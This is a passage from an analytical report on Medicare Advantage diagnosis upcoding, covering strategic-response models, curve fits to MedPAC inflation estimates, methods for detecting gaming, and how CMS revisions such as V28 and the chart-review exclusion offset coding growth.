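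An invented example shows how little this deterred an insurer. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, and the insurer submits an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,400, the average for the 20 most common categories. If CMS audits 5 percent of contracts and checks 201 random members in each, the chance that it checks this member is about 1 in 5,000, and the expected repayment is about 70 cents. If CMS audited every contract this way, the expected repayment would still be only about $14.

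The calculation changes if CMS can extrapolate by applying the sample's error rate to everyone eligible for the audit. If CMS also audited every contract, the insurer could expect to repay roughly the full $3,400 for an eligible member. It would still lose only that gain plus the cost of the coding, unless it also faced a fraud case. Audits also don't reduce the reward for a diagnosis that the chart supports, however hard the insurer had to look for it.

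In a 2023 rule, CMS adopted extrapolation for payments from 2018 onward. For 2019, it narrowed the group it would check to the 10% of each contract's members whose scores it expects an audit to lower the most. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all contracts and hire more coding staff. It had selected 58 contracts for 2018 and then selected 355 for 2019.

Humana, one of the largest insurers, challenged the 2023 rule in court over an offset that CMS had once promised, to account for looser documentation in the fee-for-service claims used to set the weights. CMS dropped the offset in the final rule and gave a different justification from the one it had proposed. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because of how CMS had adopted it, without deciding that extrapolation itself was improper. CMS filed a notice of appeal, and in March 2026 MedPAC still considered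 it uncertain how much CMS could recover.

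## Fitting a model of strategic response

A model of strategic response predicts how much reported diagnoses will change when the weights change, based on the payment for a code, the cost of finding it and the expected penalty. If the model is accurate enough, an analyst can use it before a scoring rule takes effect to estimate how fast the rule would erode.

Most such models start from the game that Hardt and colleagues proposed, in which one player publishes a rule and the other changes what it reports. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) have the second player choose the report d̃ that maximizes R(d̃) − g(d̃, d), where d is the true description, R is the payment and g is the cost of reporting d̃ when the truth is d. This form predicts very little until someone specifies R and g. Modelers often make R linear in the reported features and g quadratic in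 the change. The linear payment suits Medicare Advantage, where the risk score is mostly a sum of weights.

### The best response to a linear formula

Kaur and colleagues use this version. Let θ be the list of weights, a the list of changes in the reported features, and H a matrix of costs. The insurer chooses a to maximize:

θᵀa − ½ aᵀHa

The first term multiplies each change by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the rise in the score. The second is the cost, in the same units. With only one diagnosis the expression is θa − ½Ha². Adding slightly more of the diagnosis then earns θ per unit and costs Ha per unit, so the insurer stops where Ha = θ. The same reasoning with many diagnoses gives:

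best response: a* = H⁻¹θ

score inflation: θᵀa* = θᵀH⁻¹θ

The weights appear twice in the inflation formula. A larger weight makes each added code worth more, and it also leads the insurer to add more codes. Halving every weight therefore cuts inflation to a quarter of its original level.

In an invented example, an insurer can add two diagnoses. The features are the shares of its members reported with each one.

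| | Diagnosis 1 | Diagnosis 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Cost (diagonal entry of H) | 2 | 8 | |
| Extra members coded | 10% | 5% | |
| Rise in the average score | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Extra members coded, weights halved | 5% | 2.5% | |
| Rise in the average score, weights halved | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The second diagnosis pays twice as much, but the insurer adds it half as often because it is harder to find.

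The example assumes that looking for one diagnosis does not affect the cost of finding the other. In practice, a reviewer who has opened a chart to look for one condition can check for a second at little extra cost. The model represents this saving as a negative off-diagonal entry in H. If that entry is −2, the insurer adds the two diagnoses for 20 and 10 percent of members, respectively, and the average score rises by 0.08. This is twice the original inflation, although neither diagnosis is cheaper to find on its own.

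The prediction that halving the weights quarters inflation depends on the model's quadratic cost function. An insurer that has already paid for software and trained reviewers won't get that money back if CMS lowers the weights, and may keep using them. A cut in weights could then reduce coding by less than the model predicts.

The model also assumes that H is the same for every patient, so every score rises by the same amount and a regulator who knows H can subtract that amount. Kaur and colleagues extend the model to let the cost depend on the patient's features. This is more realistic, because adding a diagnosis the patient has may take only a chart review, while adding one the patient doesn't have risks a fraud case. Scores then rise by different amounts, so a single deduction can't correct them all.

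Costs also differ among insurers, and those with the lowest costs have the most effect on average inflation. For a diagnosis with a weight of 0.2, an insurer with a cost of 1 inflates its average score by 0.04, and one with a cost of 4 by 0.01. If the two are the same size, their average inflation is 0.025, but the formula predicts only 0.016 at their average cost of 2.5.

### An immediate jump or years of growth

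In this model, insurers move to their best response as soon as CMS publishes the weights, and inflation then stays at θᵀH⁻¹θ until the weights or costs change. Kaur and colleagues describe their model as a one-shot interaction and leave long-term dynamics to future work. In the Medicare data, however, coding kept growing for at least nine years under fixed weights in private plans, and for at least three years after the 2008 launch in hospitals.

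A simple repair is to let coders close a constant fraction of the remaining distance each year:

I(t) = I∞(1 − e^(−ρt))

I∞ is the level the original model predicts, and ρ is the speed of adjustment. Growth is fastest at the start and shrinks by the same proportion each year.

Hospitals roughly follow this pattern. MedPAC's yearly estimates of 3.5, 2.7 and 0.8 percent for 2008 to 2010 compound to 7.1 percent. The best-fitting curve closes about 40 percent of the gap each year, toward a ceiling of about 9 percent. It misses the three cumulative figures by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which is a lot when the last year's growth was 0.8 points. The curve has about 2 points left to grow after 2010, including about 0.8 in 2011. That leaves a little over 1 point between 2011 and 2019, whereas Crespin and colleagues estimated 2 percent for those eight years by a different method. The curve also puts about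 80 percent of the growth between 2011 and 2019 in the first three years, so it can't explain the surge in one heart failure code after 2016.

After 2004, coding growth among private plans' continuing members sped up. This did not fit the pattern, because adjustment toward a fixed ceiling can only slow down.

### Falling costs, copying and mistakes

Growth in inflation can speed up if finding diagnoses gets cheaper. In the model, inflation is inversely proportional to cost, so if costs fall by a constant percentage each year, inflation rises by a constant percentage. MedPAC estimates inflation under V24 at about 11 percent in 2019 and 17.7 percent in 2024. If costs fell by about 9 percent a year, that alone would explain the rise. Inflation depends on the cost relative to the payment, so a Medicare base rate that grew faster than reviewers' wages would have the same effect. Checking this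 explanation would require yearly data on what reviews cost.

Coding practices can also spread from firm to firm. Each firm may jump to its best response as soon as it adopts a practice such as chart review, but firms adopt at different times. If the others copy the adopters, adoption grows slowly at first, fastest when half have adopted, and slowly again at the end. In a hypothetical example, adopters inflate scores by 20 percent, and their share of the market rises from 10 percent to 45 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten. Average inflation across the market then rises from 2 percent to 9 percent after five years and 17 percent after ten.

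Copying is consistent with the acceleration in private plans and with the hospital takeovers of the early 1990s, when for-profit chains tended to acquire hospitals with unusual room to upcode. The wide range among the largest insurers in 2024 could mean that the practice was still spreading, but permanent differences in cost would also produce it. Data on individual firms could distinguish copying from gradual adjustment. Under copying, each firm's coding should jump once, while under gradual adjustment it should grow over several years at every firm.

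A fourth possibility is that coders respond imperfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study yes-or-no rules. If everyone knows the rule and responds perfectly, people either move exactly to the cutoff or don't move at all, so scores should bunch at the cutoff. Real data often show no bunching. Many US lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset is smooth there. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore assume that each person responds to θ + ξ, where ξ is a random error that averages zero.

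This assumption matters much less when the payment is linear. The response becomes H⁻¹(θ + ξ), whose average is still H⁻¹θ, so errors don't change average inflation and can't explain why it grows. But they make some scores rise more than others, which lowers accuracy. If insurers made fewer errors as they learned the formula, accuracy would improve while average inflation stayed the same.

| Explanation | Inflation after t years | Growth under a fixed formula |
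|---|---|---|
| Gradual adjustment | I∞(1 − e^(−ρt)) | Fast, then slowing to zero |
| Falling costs | I₀e^(δt) | Speeds up |
| Copying among firms | adopters' share × adopters' inflation | Slow, fast, slow |
| Noisy responses | θᵀH⁻¹θ on average | One jump, then none |

These explanations can combine. If hospitals adjust quickly toward a ceiling that rises slowly as coding gets cheaper, the result is a jump followed by a gradual rise, as in the data after 2008.

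### Two curves through the same points

The choice of curve matters most for a long forecast, and the published series is too short to settle it. MedPAC's estimates under V24 are 11, 12, 13, 17 and 17 percent for 2019 through 2023, and about 17.7 percent for 2024. Since inflation was already well above zero in 2019, the saturating curve needs a starting level I₀:

I(t) = I∞ − (I∞ − I₀)e^(−ρt)

The table compares a straight line with two saturating curves, all fitted to the six points by least squares. In the last column, the share of the gap closed each year is fixed at 20 percent and only the other values are fitted. The typical miss is the root-mean-square error.

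| | Straight line | Best saturating curve | Faster saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 1.5 points | 10% of the remaining gap | 20% of the remaining gap |
| Ceiling | none | 29% | 21% |
| Typical miss | 0.82 points | 0.79 points | 0.83 points |
| Inflation in 2024 | 18.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Inflation in 2029 | 25.9% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| Inflation in 2034 | 33.4% | 25.2% | 21.1% |

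All three fit about equally well. They differ by less than a point in 2024 but by 12 points ten years later. If costs kept falling by 9 percent a year, inflation would be higher still, at about 46 percent in 2034. These figures assume continued use of V24, so they aren't forecasts of what Medicare will pay under its successor.

The evidence for any ceiling comes from a single year, 2024. Without that point, the straight line fits better than any saturating curve. The points are also uncertain, since most are rounded to a whole percent and MedPAC considers 2022 and 2023 atypical because of the pandemic.

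Three more years under V24 would probably have been enough to tell the line from the faster curve, because the two would be more than 3 points apart by 2027. MedPAC can still score new diagnoses with V24's weights, as it did for 2024. But insurers now have less reason to look for codes that raise scores only under V24, so later scores won't show what insurers would have done if CMS had kept V24.

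Data from within each year could help measure how fast insurers adjust to the new formula. If two insurers each add a new diagnosis for 20 percent of members, one in January and the other in December, a yearly count is the same for both. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, propose estimators that also use the date of each new code. The estimators average how long members have had the code by the end of the year, counting zero for members who never receive it, and compare the result with fee-for-service Medicare. They can also adjust for diagnoses that fee-for-service doctors fail to repeat from one year to the next.

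So far, Enache and Rose have tested the estimators only on simulated records. They note that researchers have no individual-level Medicare data that labels upcoded diagnoses, so the two built software that generates such data from a national health survey. In those simulations, the estimators recovered differences in upcoding both within and between years. Missing fee-for-service diagnoses affected them less than they did an estimator similar to MedPAC's demographic method.

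### What reported diagnoses can't reveal

More data on coding would not by themselves reveal an insurer's costs. Chang and colleagues give each plan a number λ that measures its reluctance to game. A plan with true diagnosis rate d* chooses the reported rate d that maximizes:

R(d) − λc(d − d*)

In their example the reward is R(d) = d and the cost is c(x) = x². This cost omits the factor of ½ in the earlier formula, so the best response is d = d* + 1/(2λ). An outsider sees d but not d*, so a high reported rate could come from a plan that games heavily or from one whose members are sick.

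Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate gives only a lower bound on λ. In this example the bound is 1/(2d), and λ equals it only if every reported diagnosis is false. If they are all true, λ is infinite. Any value in between is consistent with the same reported rate.

Ranking plans by this bound can reverse their true order, as it does for the two plans in the example. The last row is an added calculation.

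| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reluctance to game, λ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for Plan 1's members | 10% | 6.7% |

Plan 1 reports twice its members' true rate, but Plan 2 looks worse because its members are sicker. The last row puts the plans in the right order because it compares them on the same people. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that if all plans face the same rewards and the same form of cost function, the plan that would report more diagnoses for a given population has the lower λ.

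Nobody observes what Plan 2 would report for Plan 1's members, so analysts must estimate it from similar people in Plan 2. The comparison is valid only if the data include everything that affects both a person's health and their choice of plan, and if every kind of person could be in either plan. The method also attributes every remaining difference to gaming, including any that comes from better care.

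Chang and colleagues tested the ranking on simulated data with 20 plans of 500 members each. They measured what share of the five worst offenders an auditor would catch by auditing the seven highest-ranked plans. When members' health differed strongly between plans, the best version of the method caught 86 percent, compared with 52 percent for a standard technique that looks for unusual records. When members were alike across plans, that advantage disappeared. Ranking plans by payout alone did worse than choosing at random when the differences in health were largest, because the plans with the sickest members were the least inclined to game.

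Chang and colleagues' test on Medicare records is much weaker. They used fee-for-service claims for 37,893 people, treated each state as a single coder, and ranked states by how often doctors diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics on health care in each state. States that ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, but the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, about five should have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Fee-for-service doctors also have less reason than private insurers to add diagnoses.

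Auditors can use a ranking to decide where to start, but a regulator who wants to set a deduction needs to know the size of the response. Kaur and colleagues give an example with one feature whose correct weight is 1 and whose inflation at that weight could be from 0.5 to 2.5. If the regulator deducts the midpoint of 1.5, the squared error due to gaming could be as high as 1. If the regulator halves the weight and deducts nothing, inflation is at most 0.625, and the worst-case error is 0.64, including the accuracy lost by using the wrong weight. Smaller weights can therefore protect against uncertainty about costs.

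### Separating false codes from genuine change

A higher diagnosis rate can also reflect a real change in health. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, separate real changes from misreporting by looking at later outcomes, because a serious disease raises a patient's risk of death and a false code for it does not.

In a simplified invented case, a disease raises the risk of death within a year by 10 percentage points. Among a plan's members, those with the code are only 7 points more likely to die than similar members without it. If the plan reports every true case, then 30 percent of its codes are false:

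share of false codes = 1 − (7 / 10)

The full method lets the effect of the disease vary with a patient's characteristics. It estimates the true effect from data collected where nobody had a reason to misreport. Zapzalka and colleagues use fee-for-service claims.

They first simulated loan applicants who lied about having a job, using the characteristics of 30,000 real credit card customers. The method recovered the true rate of lying regardless of how many applicants had really found work. A simpler method, which measured how much the reported employment rate had changed, counted new jobs as lies. The estimates were noisier when having a job had only a small effect on the outcome.

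For the Medicare test, Zapzalka and colleagues studied people who switched from fee-for-service to private plans. These people's earlier diagnoses came from fee-for-service claims, so the new insurer couldn't have influenced them. Estimated misreporting was significantly above zero for two condition categories that raised payments, malnutrition and one other, and close to zero for two that did not. For the other category that raised payments, they also estimated rates separately for five insurers, and two of the rates were significantly above zero.

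The test covers only conditions with a large effect on mortality, because Zapzalka and colleagues excluded any that raised the risk of death by less than 10 points. That cutoff would exclude many common diagnoses.

The method also treats fee-for-service records as the truth, although fee-for-service doctors leave some conditions off their claims. If they record mainly severe cases while a private plan also finds mild ones, the plan's codes will predict fewer deaths even if every code is correct. The method would count some of those correct codes as false. The two categories that don't affect payment can't rule this out, because insurers have no reason to search for mild cases of those conditions. The result is still useful for measuring erosion, because a code that predicts less illness than it used to makes the score less accurate whether or not the code is false.

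### Measuring the cost directly

The Kenyan phone experiment avoided the problem of unknown costs by paying people to change their behavior. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, uses the same linear payment and quadratic cost as Kaur and colleagues. The researchers first recorded how participants used their phones in weeks when their behavior didn't affect their pay. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen reward for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

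The best-response formula then gives a cost parameter of β/Δ when a payment of β per action changes behavior by Δ. Random assignment keeps people who receive many calls from looking as though they responded strongly to the reward. Björkegren and colleagues also let each person's costs differ by a factor for gaming ability. This ability varied widely, and most of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers had measured, although people who called themselves tech-savvy found it easier to change their behavior.

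The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated costs of changing behavior, in US cents per squared action. The cost parameter is 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so the same payment per action would raise the number of texts about 14 times as much as the number of calls. Calls received cost about twice as much to change as calls made. Some estimates are in the millions or billions, which in practice means that the behavior barely responded.

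The researchers used these costs to fit the rule that anticipated manipulation. In the later version of the study, disclosure reduced that rule's performance by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points) and the standard rule's by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 points). The earlier version reported about 8 and 23 percent. The size of the advantage is uncertain given these standard errors, but a simple model with measured costs still improved decisions about real people who were trying to game it.

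Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether a survey could replace the experiment by asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, whereas the experiment measured a ratio of 14. The model still predicted that a rule for guessing income that used the survey costs would get about 80 percent of the improvement available from the measured costs when participants knew the rule. For the other rule they examined, which guessed intelligence, the survey costs brought no improvement.

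The closest Medicare equivalent is the 1988 price change, which altered hospitals' rewards for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. But it changed each price only once, while the app offered up to six reward sizes, including penalties, for the same behavior. With the Medicare data, testing whether the response grows in proportion to the reward therefore requires comparing different illnesses, which may also differ in how hard their complications are to find.

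## Revising the rule and measuring what each revision gained

Since 2010, CMS has responded to coding growth both by lowering every private-plan score by the same percentage and by changing which diagnoses count and how much each one adds to the payment. Dividing the size of each correction by the usual yearly rate of coding growth shows roughly how many years of growth it offset.

### The flat deduction

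Since 2010 the law has required CMS to reduce private-plan scores to offset heavier coding. MedPAC reports that CMS set the reduction at 3.41 percent for 2010 through 2013. Congress then imposed a minimum of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose gradually to about 5.9 percent in 2018. That minimum stays in force until CMS adopts a formula that uses the private plans' own data.

The first deduction was probably too small from the start. The Government Accountability Office estimated inflation in 2010 at 4.8 to 7.1 percent, which would have required a deduction of 4.6 to 6.6 percent to offset.

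A larger deduction lowers gross inflation only if insurers respond by coding less, and there is little sign that they did. Among people who stayed in private plans, scores rose faster relative to fee-for-service scores in 2010–13 than in earlier years. After the deduction reached 5.9 percent, gross inflation rose from 10 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2022. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, say that insurers adapted to the deduction by using technology and developing better coding practices. But coding was already growing, and much of the increase might have happened without any change in the deduction.

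A flat deduction has little effect on coding because it lowers every payment by the same percentage. It reduces what Mr. Smith's plan earns from the obesity diagnosis in his chart from $2,092 a year to $1,968, but the diagnosis still raises the payment for him by 18 percent. Obesity still pays 1.12 times as much as diabetes, so the insurer has no reason to look for different conditions. In the best-response model with quadratic costs, cutting every weight by 5.9 percent leads insurers to add 5.9 percent fewer codes, so gross inflation of 15 percent would fall only to about 14 percent.

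Removing a category cuts the payment for it to zero. If CMS instead gives a mild and a severe form of a disease the same weight, an insurer gains nothing by reporting the severe form rather than the mild one. But both changes can raise the payment for other codes, because refitting the model shifts some of the cost of treating the condition to their weights.

In its final notice for 2027, CMS kept the flat 5.9 percent deduction, although several commenters had asked for a tiered one with larger cuts for insurers that code more heavily. If an insurer's past coding determined its tier, an extra code would be worth less, because coding more now could mean a larger deduction later.

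### The 2014 model

Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in a formula that left out some diagnoses that private plans reported more often than fee-for-service doctors. MedPAC estimates this lowered coding intensity by about 2.5 points compared with the previous formula. In a letter to CMS, MedPAC (2026) gives a range of 2 to 2.5 points.

The 2.5-point gain lasted about two years. Gross inflation rose from 8 percent in 2016, when the phase-in ended, to 11 percent in 2019. The Medicaid correction of 2017 removed about a point of inflation that came from who enrolls rather than how insurers code. Without that correction, inflation would have risen by about 4 points in three years, a rate that cancels 2.5 points in just under two years. Because MedPAC rounds its yearly figures to a whole percent, the true time could be between one and a half and two and a half years.

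MedPAC also found that coding intensity grew faster between 2014 and 2015, during the phase-in. Insurers may adapt quickly to a revision because they already have the staff and software to look for diagnoses and need only change which ones they look for.

### V28 in its first year

V28 made a much larger difference. MedPAC scored the same members for 2024 with both formulas and found that private-plan scores were about 18 percent above fee-for-service levels under V24 and about 9 percent under V28, a difference of 8.8 points before rounding. V28 determined only a third of each payment that year, but Johnson estimates in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation* that Medicare would have paid $10 billion more if it had used V24 alone.

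In V28, CMS dropped angina, a type of chest pain, which the heaviest-coding fifth of private-plan contracts had reported 2.5 times as often as fee-for-service doctors did. It also gave the three diabetes categories the same weight, so a plan gets paid for recording diabetes but gets nothing extra for recording a complication of it. Private plans had been reporting diabetes without complications less often than fee-for-service doctors, and diabetes with complications far more often.

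Johnson examined the ten conditions that contributed most to coding intensity under V24. The codes that V28 excludes accounted for 30 percent of the difference in coding rates between private plans and fee-for-service Medicare, mostly in vascular disease, mental health, and blood and immune disorders. The other 70 percent came from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Of those codes, 29 made up 52 percent of the total difference, so CMS could still target a short list. These percentages are based on how often insurers report each code, so they don't translate directly into dollars.

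V28 lowered scores most at the insurers that coded most heavily, which a flat deduction can't do. The table groups insurers by their coding intensity under V24 in 2024.

| Coding intensity under V24 | Share of members | Average change under V28 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −10% | 0.2% | +0.3 points |
| −10 to 0% | 4.8% | −1.6 points |
| 0 to 5% | 9.1% | −7.9 points |
| 5 to 10% | 4.2% | −5.0 points |
| 10 to 15% | 19.3% | −5.5 points |
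| 15 to 20% | 30.8% | −8.5 points |
| 20 to 25% | 20.0% | −11.5 points |
| Above 25% | 1.5% | −23.3 points |

The effect still varied a great deal among similar insurers. Three with coding intensity between 14.5 and 14.9 percent under V24 fell to 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 percent under V28, presumably because they had relied on different codes.

Nobody yet knows how fast insurers will find replacements for the codes they lost. MedPAC has V28 scores only for 2024, and those scores use diagnoses from 2023, the year CMS published the formula. Insurers had at most part of that year to change what doctors recorded. The 8.8-point drop is therefore close to what V28 would produce if insurers didn't adapt.

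MedPAC expected some adaptation even in the first year, because of what happened after 2014. It calculated that V28 would have lowered coding intensity by an average of 7.7 points from 2021 through 2023, and predicted that the effect would shrink to 6.9 points in 2024. The measured effect was larger than either figure. MedPAC calculated the earlier scores itself from records of medical visits, while the 2024 scores are official, so the comparison doesn't prove that the effect grew. But there is no sign of the quick rebound MedPAC had allowed for.

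Correa and Patil report that companies already sell training programs, coding manuals and AI tools designed for the new formula. These products are evidence of effort, but only weak evidence of how much that effort will raise scores.

### Chart reviews with no link to a visit

In 2027, CMS will begin excluding unlinked chart reviews, which are those not tied to a medical visit. Its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that this will lower payments by 1.53 percent, or that it would lower them by 1.78 percent without the exception for members who switch insurers.

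MedPAC and CMS disagree about how many of these diagnoses insurers will recapture by linking the reviews to visits. In its letter to CMS, MedPAC estimates that 42 percent of the chart reviews in 2023 records were unlinked. It could match 80 percent of those to a recorded visit by the same person on the same dates, and 86 percent to one on overlapping dates. MedPAC therefore expects much smaller savings than CMS does. If insurers linked 80 percent of these unlinked reviews and the diagnoses were spread evenly among them, the savings would fall to about 0.3 percent.

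Matching dates don't guarantee that the notes from the visit support the diagnosis, so some of those links might fail. But the economist Matthew Fiedler points out in a letter published by Brookings (2026) that an insurer that can't link a review can still ask a doctor to record the condition at the next visit. He also notes that some insurers already link nearly all their chart reviews, which suggests that linking is usually feasible. An earlier study found that unlinked reviews raised scores by about 1.8 percent in 2021, so the CMS estimate seems to assume that insurers will recapture very little.

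KFF gives another reason to expect a small effect. Vascular disease was among the conditions that insurers most often added through unlinked reviews in 2022, and Medicare has since stopped paying for many vascular disease codes under V28.

Relinking reviews costs money, and insurers would probably pass some of the cost on to Medicare and their members. Fiedler argues that a larger flat deduction could lower payments by the same amount without that expense. Insurers also couldn't avoid the deduction by relabeling records, but it would take just as much from those that code lightly.

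In January, CMS had proposed a bigger change, which was to refit the formula to fee-for-service data from 2023 and 2024 instead of 2018 and 2019. MedPAC supported the refit but warned of an anomaly in the new data. Fee-for-service spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, had grown from about $1 billion in 2021 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and CMS expected new payment rules to cut it sharply. The refitted weights would have reflected a cost that had mostly disappeared. In April, CMS decided to keep the existing V28 weights for 2027 to give insurers more time to adjust to them.

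That decision removed most of the expected correction. Fiedler added up the CMS estimates for the January proposals, which were −3.32 percent for the refit and the yearly rescaling of scores, −1.53 percent for chart reviews, and +2.45 percent for underlying growth in private-plan scores, and found that the coding gap would fall by 2.4 points. The final figures are −1.12 percent for rescaling alone, −1.53 percent for chart reviews, and +2.50 percent for underlying growth, so the gap would fall by less than 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 4 percent gap that MedPAC projects for 2026 would therefore remain in 2027. If insurers recaptured every diagnosis lost to the chart-review change, the gap would grow by about 1.4 points.

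### Years of growth offset

To convert a correction into years, suppose it offsets total growth of G and private-plan scores grow by g a year relative to fee-for-service scores:

years offset = ln(1 + G) / ln(1 + g)

The table uses coding growth rates of 1.0 and 1.6 percent, the two ends of the range under a fixed formula, and 0.6 percent, the slower rate from 2023 to 2024. All results are calculated from the published figures.

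| Revision | Growth offset | Years at 1.6% | Years at 1.0% | Years at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction of 3.41%, 2010 | 3.5% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Increase to 4.9%, 2014 | 1.6% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Increase to 5.9%, by 2018 | 1.1% | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2014 model | 2.3% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| V28 | 8.1% | 4.9 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Chart review exclusion, 2027 | 1.6% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| The same, with 80% recaptured | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

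Congress spread the last increase in the deduction over four years, so it offset about a quarter of a percent a year. That was at most about a quarter of the growth in that time. V28 offset more growth than all the increases in the deduction combined. How long its gain lasts depends heavily on the growth rate.

A revision's gain will disappear sooner if coding grows faster just after the revision than under a fixed formula, as it did in 2014–15. Only the 2014 model has a long enough record to check, and its gain lasted about two years, as expected from the two faster rates.

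### Which diagnoses to drop

A revision should be tested on how well it predicts costs as well as on coding intensity. A formula that ignored diagnoses altogether would have no coding intensity, but it would predict costs badly. Kaur and colleagues study a regulator who can drop some features and shrink the weights of the rest to balance gaming against accuracy. They find that dropping features just because they are easy to manipulate is generally a mistake.

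The regulator in their model shrinks weights with ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. A higher λ produces smaller weights.

An invented example with one diagnosis shows why shrinking can work better than dropping. The diagnosis has a correct weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and it is easy to add, so insurers inflate the score by 1.5w² when its weight is w. Apart from error that no formula could remove, the squared error is:

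error = (1 − w)² + (1.5w²)²

| | Weight | Error from lost prediction | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep at full weight | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Drop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Keep at half weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Halving the diagnosis's weight is better than dropping the diagnosis, and dropping it is better than leaving its weight unchanged. Gaming falls with the square of the weight, so the first reductions prevent a lot of inflation and lose little accuracy.

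With many features, Kaur and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a chosen set can do than the best linear rule that has no constant deduction:

extra error ≤ prediction lost − gaming avoided + mismatch in costs

Dropping features loses little predictive accuracy when the remaining features carry the same information. The mismatch arises because ridge regression has only one λ, which can't suit all the remaining diagnoses if some are much easier to add than others. A group of easily added diagnoses can therefore be worth keeping if it predicts costs well and its members are about equally easy to add. For diagnoses that the regulator can't drop, Kaur and colleagues suggest audits that make them harder, or more equally hard, to add.

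The case for dropping a feature is strongest when a substitute exists. In one example, a feature predicts the outcome, but nobody knows exactly how easy it is to manipulate. A second feature is harder to manipulate on average and has a correlation of 0.98 with the first. Keeping the first at full weight and deducting the expected inflation gives a worst-case error of 1. Keeping both and shrinking their weights lowers the error to 0.24. Using only the second gives 0.27 without shrinking and 0.17 with it, so the regulator does best by dropping the first feature and shrinking the weight on the second.

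Kaur and colleagues then tested the approach on 5,000 simulated Medicare patients generated with Enache and Rose's software. Only 30 of V28's 115 condition categories appeared in the data. They treated V28's published weights as the true costs, and used the extra diagnoses that private plans report to set how easy each category was to manipulate.

For comparison, they used a proposal by Kronick and colleagues to drop the ten groups of diagnoses that add most to coding intensity, six of which appeared in the simulated data. The best formula kept 20 of the 30 categories, including some from those six groups. A formula with 25 categories did almost as well, and the five it dropped were all outside the six groups. After insurers responded, its squared error was about 40 percent lower than that of a formula that kept all 30 categories and only shrank their weights. It also did better than the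 Kronick proposal, and better than choosing categories only by how well they predict costs or only by how easy they are to manipulate.

None of the formulas in this comparison includes a deduction like the one CMS applies, which already removes some of the error left in the simulation. The 40 percent is therefore not an estimate of what CMS would gain by choosing categories this way. It is still a reason for CMS to check how well a category predicts costs, and what could replace it, before dropping it because of heavy coding.

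## Modeling a rule that is retrained again and again

Even if a regulator chooses weights that anticipate one round of gaming, coders respond to those weights, and the regulator then refits the formula on the records they changed. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which this cycle settles.

### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the rule, such as a list of weights, and D(θ) for the data that appear once the rule is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the rule's error on a single case z. Retraining picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

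θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule. It is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower average loss, with each rule measured on the data it would produce.

Whether retraining reaches a stable rule depends on three constants. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the rule changes:

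distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average change per case that would turn one set into the other. If raising a weight by 0.1 leads insurers to add a yes-or-no diagnosis for 5 percent of members, the data have moved by 0.05, so ε is at least 0.05/0.1, or 0.5.

The second constant, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one. If γ is close to zero, many rules do almost equally well, and a small change in the data can move the best rule a long way. The third, β, is the maximum change in the slope of the loss when the rule or the case changes by one unit.

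Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable rule. After each round, the distance to that rule is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. They also show that retraining can fail to converge when ε is γ/β or more.

In an invented example, a payer sets the price of one type of hospital stay at last year's average cost. Hospitals spend $5,000 per stay plus ε dollars for every dollar they receive. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below γ/β = 1.

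| Year | Payment if ε = 0.5 | Payment if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $7,500 | $11,000 |
| 3 | $8,750 | $18,200 |
| 4 | $9,375 | $26,840 |
| 5 | $9,688 | $37,208 |
| Long run | $10,000 | no limit |

In the middle column each increase is half the one before. In the last column each is 20 percent larger than the one before.

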